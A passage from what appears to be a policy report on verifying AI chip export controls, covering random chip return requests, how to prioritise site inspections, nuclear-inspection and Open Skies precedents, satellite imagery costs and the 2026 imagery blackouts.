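They rate random return requests as highly effective, although nobody uses them yet to enforce export controls. The verifier picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This deadline leaves little time to retrieve a chip from another country. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs were missing, a random request for ten GPUs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one missing one. Like sampling from a declaration, this method finds missing chips but not extra ones.

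The owner may refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the owner has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a refusal would leave the verifier with the same ambiguous estimate as before.

### Choosing which sites to visit

A simple way to rank sites is to multiply the chance that each one has undeclared chips by how many it would have. The declared site with an estimate of 140 MW had an 11% chance of hiding 27,500 H100s, or about 2,900 expected H100s. An undeclared 10 MW building that has passed two independent tests, as in the earlier search example, might have a 47% chance of holding 6,900 H100s, or about 3,200 expected. The two sites are similar priorities, even though the smaller one is much more likely to have undeclared chips.

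The ranking should also reflect what the verifier could learn without a visit. The owner of the declared site might provide an equipment list that explains the mismatch. The undeclared building may have no known owner to ask, so an inspection could be the only way to find out what it contains.

Some visits should be random. If the verifier inspects only the largest mismatches, an owner who works out the cutoff can safely hide anything below it. Random visits remove that safe margin and provide the unbiased sample needed to measure the errors that site estimates share.

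### What nuclear inspectors do with satellite images

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, already compares declarations with other evidence. Baker explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check those accounts. The agency also looks for undeclared facilities by investigating sites that seem suspicious based on its own information or tips from national intelligence agencies.

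The International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on declared facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald describe how it then moved to a "state-level" approach, which considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. A chip verifier that only inspected declared data centres would similarly risk missing undeclared ones.

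Satellite images are now a routine part of this work. Under a stronger type of agreement called an Additional Protocol, states also provide a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it. Analysts check these against commercial satellite images for buildings the state left out or new construction that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Inspectors use the images to plan their routes and decide which buildings to ask to enter.

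North Korea's case shows how a mismatch can lead to a demand for access. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Satellite images supplied by the United States then showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared and seemed to have disguised. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

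Inspectors used the images to decide where to look, but the evidence that contradicted the declaration came from the chemistry of the samples. AI chips offer no equivalent evidence, because a chip leaves almost no physical trace once its owner removes it from a rack, while plutonium and enriched uranium leave particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces years later.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they are separate items with serial numbers and an inspector with full access can count them exactly. Nuclear plants handle material as powders and liquids, so inspectors have to decide whether a small shortfall is theft or measurement error.

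Defining how many chips matter is harder than defining how much plutonium does. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, a figure based on physics, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling as algorithms improve. An owner can also switch chips from permitted to prohibited work without any change an inspector could see, whereas turning spent reactor fuel into bomb material takes a specialised plant.

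Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection system has had no known major failures, although only a few known attempts at serious violations have tested it. Governments built that system up from weaker ones, beginning with inspections of research reactors alone. Baker argues that AI verification could also start as a limited system, whose powers governments could expand quickly if they came to see the risks as more urgent. Avellar and Grunewald see checks on exported chips as a possible place to start.

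## What a search costs and who can carry it out

Commercial satellite images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some sellers now charge less. SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025), an online marketplace's price list, starts at $8 for an existing image with 50-centimetre resolution and $12 for a new one. SkyWatch's *Vantor* lists June 2026 prices for images from the American satellite operator Vantor on the marketplace that Epoch AI mostly uses. The American reseller LandInfo (2026) sells images from both Vantor and its European competitor Airbus.

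| Seller and resolution | Existing image, per km² | New image, per km² | Smallest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyFi, 50 cm | $8 | $12 | 5 km² existing, 25 km² new |
| SkyWatch, Vantor, 50 cm | $14 | $25 | 1 km² |
| SkyWatch, Vantor, 30 cm | $19 | $29 | 1 km² |
| LandInfo, Vantor, 30 cm | $25.50 | $32.50 | 25 km² |
| LandInfo, Airbus, 30 cm | $22.50 | $32.50 | 25 km² existing, 100 km² new |

A seller's minimum order can matter more than its price per square kilometre. A new image of a single building might cost $29 from SkyWatch, but $3,250 from LandInfo if an Airbus satellite takes it.

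Thermal images are more expensive. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page from a Berlin-based marketplace, lists new HotSat scenes of 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres from 113,700 credits and existing ones for half that. If a credit costs about one cent, a new scene starts at about $1,100, or $72 per square kilometre.

### Searching a whole country or 2,000 places

China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. Buying existing images of the whole country once, at $15 per square kilometre, would cost $144 million. Those images have a resolution of 50 centimetres, which is too coarse to show the fans on air-cooled chillers. New 30-centimetre images at SkyWatch's price would cost $278 million. A large buyer could negotiate a discount and use free images to rule out deserts and mountains. Ruling out 90% of the country would reduce the $144 million to $14.4 million.

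A guided search starts from a list of places suggested by permits, tips, power records and free images. For 2,000 places of 25 square kilometres each, new images at $30 per square kilometre would cost $1.5 million. If the verifier already knew which buildings to check and could order 1 square kilometre for each, the images would cost about $60,000.

Avoiding clouds raises the cost of a search. LandInfo's standard terms for new Vantor images allow up to 15% cloud cover, which could hide an entire data centre campus in a 25-square-kilometre image. Lowering the limit to 5% costs another $20 per square kilometre, or $1 million for the guided search. LandInfo also charges 80% more for new 30-centimetre images in some high-demand areas. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, and SkyFi lists a 25-square-kilometre radar scene at about 50-centimetre resolution for $950, but the Federation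 of American Scientists leaves the usefulness of radar for tracking data centres to future research.

The next table adds the remaining costs, assuming that a classifier flags 10,000 buildings in the whole-country search, as in the earlier example with a million buildings, and that the guided search has 2,000 candidates. An analyst who costs $150,000 a year spends a day on each candidate. A tenth of the candidates remain suspicious, and each gets four thermal images and a $20,000 visit. The labour and visit costs are rough assumptions.

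| Item | Whole country | 2,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| First images | $144 million | $1.5 million |
| Surcharge for clearer skies | None, since the buyer can choose clear existing images | $1.0 million |
| Three repeat images of each candidate, 1 km² each | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Analysts' time | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Thermal images | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Visits | $20 million | $4.0 million |
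| Total | $176 million | $8.9 million |

Images make up over 80% of the cost of the whole-country search. Visits are the largest cost in the guided search, and most of them would probably be to buildings with no hidden chips. If analysts could explain only half of the 2,000 places, visits would cost $20 million instead of $4 million.

Spending more on analysis before sending anyone is therefore worthwhile. An extra day of an analyst's time per candidate costs about $670, so it saves money if it rules out more than one candidate in 30. Repeat images are also good value if the seller accepts small orders. With a minimum order of 25 square kilometres, three repeat images of every candidate in the guided search would cost $4.4 million.

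The $8.9 million does not include the cost of compiling the list, which depends on how much information the verifier can get from power companies and customs offices.

### The cost compared with the chips

At the Supermicro price, a million missing H100e would be worth $18 billion. The whole-country search would cost about 1% of that, and the guided search about 0.05%. Many of the missing chips may be in clusters too small to find, but even if only a tenth were in large sites, those chips would be worth $1.8 billion, about ten times the cost of the whole-country search.

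The searches can also be compared by the cost of finding each extra site. Suppose a country has 100 hidden sites of 10,000 H100e, and the verifier's list includes half of them. With two tests that each catch 95% of sites, the guided search would find about 45 and the whole-country search about 90. Finding the extra 45 sites would cost $167 million, or $3.7 million each, while the chips in each site would be worth $180 million. Even if hiding reduced the number of extra sites found to four or five, finding each one would cost less than $45 million.

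Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the hardware at a 10 MW site would cost $260 million. Its *Google Omaha* entry lists that data centre's capital cost as $9.0 billion, about a thousand times the cost of the guided search.

A verifier usually wouldn't get to keep the chips it finds, so their price is only a rough guide to what a search is worth. But the price does show that a government willing to negotiate over this much hardware could afford to look for it. Research groups are much more limited by money, and anyone can have trouble getting access to images or buildings.

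### Research groups and governments

Research groups can buy existing images and order new ones without permission from the country being photographed. Epoch AI does both, and sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones. SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* advertises existing images from $15 and new ones from $200, so a newspaper or a small nonprofit could afford to check a tip. The Federation of American Scientists, however, says recent high-resolution images are often prohibitively expensive, costing hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and warns that interpreting them takes training.

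Outside researchers have found secret sites in commercial satellite images before. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how images from Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, exposed Chinese missile silos to the public. This is an encouraging precedent for searching a large country, although evenly spaced silos in a desert are easier to recognise than a data hall in an industrial park.

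Governments can combine commercial images with pictures from their own satellites, and use intercepted communications and informants to decide where to look. *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the US military bought commercial pictures of China's naval fleet even though it has its own spy satellites. A government without such satellites can buy guaranteed capacity. *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (Planet Labs, 2026) announced that German civil authorities would get exclusive use of high-resolution satellite capacity.

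A treaty body could have its own image analysts, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding a commitment not to interfere with remote sensing, like those in the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Under such a rule, building a roof over the chillers just to hide them could itself be a violation.

Aircraft are harder to use abroad. A nonprofit could commission flights over Colossus, but a foreign verifier would need an agreement to do the same over a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

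### Overflights under the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies shows what such an agreement could look like. NATO countries and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Each member had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights over any part of its territory. The visiting country gave at least 72 hours' notice and flew with host-country representatives on board. Cameras could have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, and any member could get copies of the pictures. Members had flown more than 1,500 missions by the end of 2019.

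These terms would suit a search for data centres fairly well. A resolution of 30 centimetres is sharp enough to show the fans on a chiller. The treaty also allowed infrared scanners with 50-centimetre resolution, seven times finer than HotSat-2's. An owner with 72 hours' warning could switch off its computers and let the cooling equipment go cold, but could hardly remove it in that time.

The Open Skies Treaty weakened because the United States and Russia, its two most important members, stopped trusting each other to follow it. The United States accused Russia of limiting the length of flights over Kaliningrad, banning flights near Georgia's breakaway regions and refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Russia denied breaking the treaty and complained about American restrictions on its own flights. American critics also argued that satellites had made the flights unnecessary and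 that Russia was using them to gather intelligence on infrastructure. The United States left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not share their images with the United States.

An agreement on AI chips would face the same disputes over sensitive areas, since some data centres are on or near military bases. It would also need to include China, which never joined the treaty. Satellites can replace some of the lost flights, but their thermal images are less detailed and they don't bring the two sides' inspectors into regular contact.

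### When sellers withhold images

Satellite operators don't need permission from the countries they photograph, but they are subject to their own governments. Access to imagery can disappear quickly, as it did in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

On 6 March, Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, according to *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). It soon extended the delay to 14 days. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Vantor said nobody had contacted it, but that it was already limiting who could buy or order images of parts of the Middle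 East.

Planet Labs had restored its images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Other restrictions lasted longer. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping reported in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk, but had included some places in Europe and North America over the previous six months. In November the *New York Times* reported that the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold images, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). In December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that companies were restricting images of the Middle East and that US officials feared Iran was using the images to target American bases.

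The Gulf states are also building large data centres, including the one in Ajman. A verifier that relied on Planet Labs could have gone about four months without new images of them. That gap is tolerable for tracking construction that takes 18 to 30 months, particularly if the company later releases the missing images, but it is a serious problem for an agreement that requires monitoring the largest clusters from the first day.

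CJR explains that the US government also has a formal power, known as "shutter control", to order American satellite operators to withhold images for national security. The licences that operators need have included this power since 1992, but the government has never formally used it. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. Under rules introduced in 2020, any restriction should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

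A verifier can protect itself against blackouts by buying images from several countries. During the 2026 blackout, journalists bought images from Airbus and from sellers in South Korea, Australia and Germany, and used free ones from the European Sentinel satellites. LandInfo sells 50-centimetre images from South Korea's KOMPSAT-3 for $8 per square kilometre, so the alternatives need not be more expensive. Buying from several countries also matters if the suspected site is in the seller's own country. The US government might pressure American companies not to sell images of an American data centre, but it has much less influence over a Chinese satellite operator.

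Governments can also cut off their partners' access to images. In 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. A treaty body that got its images through one member's account could likewise lose access whenever that member objected to a search.

### Evidence that governments keep secret

A government that finds a hidden data centre may be unwilling to show how it found it. In 2019 President Trump posted a picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite watchers worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. Analysts could then estimate how sharp the satellite's images were. The owner of a data centre can hide it better if they know what a satellite can see and when it passes overhead.

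Secrecy also makes an accusation less convincing, because other countries can't check the evidence. The United States shared satellite images of North Korea's suspected waste sites with nuclear inspectors, but a government may not always be willing to do that. It could instead give the verifier only the coordinates. The verifier can then order its own commercial image, for as little as $29, and show it to everyone.

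A commercial picture can show that a building has unusual cooling, but it won't confirm an intercepted message about what is inside. Sharing coordinates that came from an employee can also be dangerous, since sudden interest in an obscure building might expose that person.

If a government does release its images, others can test whether they are genuine. When Iran published pictures of damage to American bases in 2026, *Washington Post* reporters compared them with older Planet Labs images and lower-resolution European ones. CJR reports that the comparisons suggested the pictures were genuine, even though Iran was at war with the United States. A verifier could use the same method to check for added or missing buildings in a rival government's images, but free 10-metre images would be too coarse to show whether someone had altered a row of chillers.
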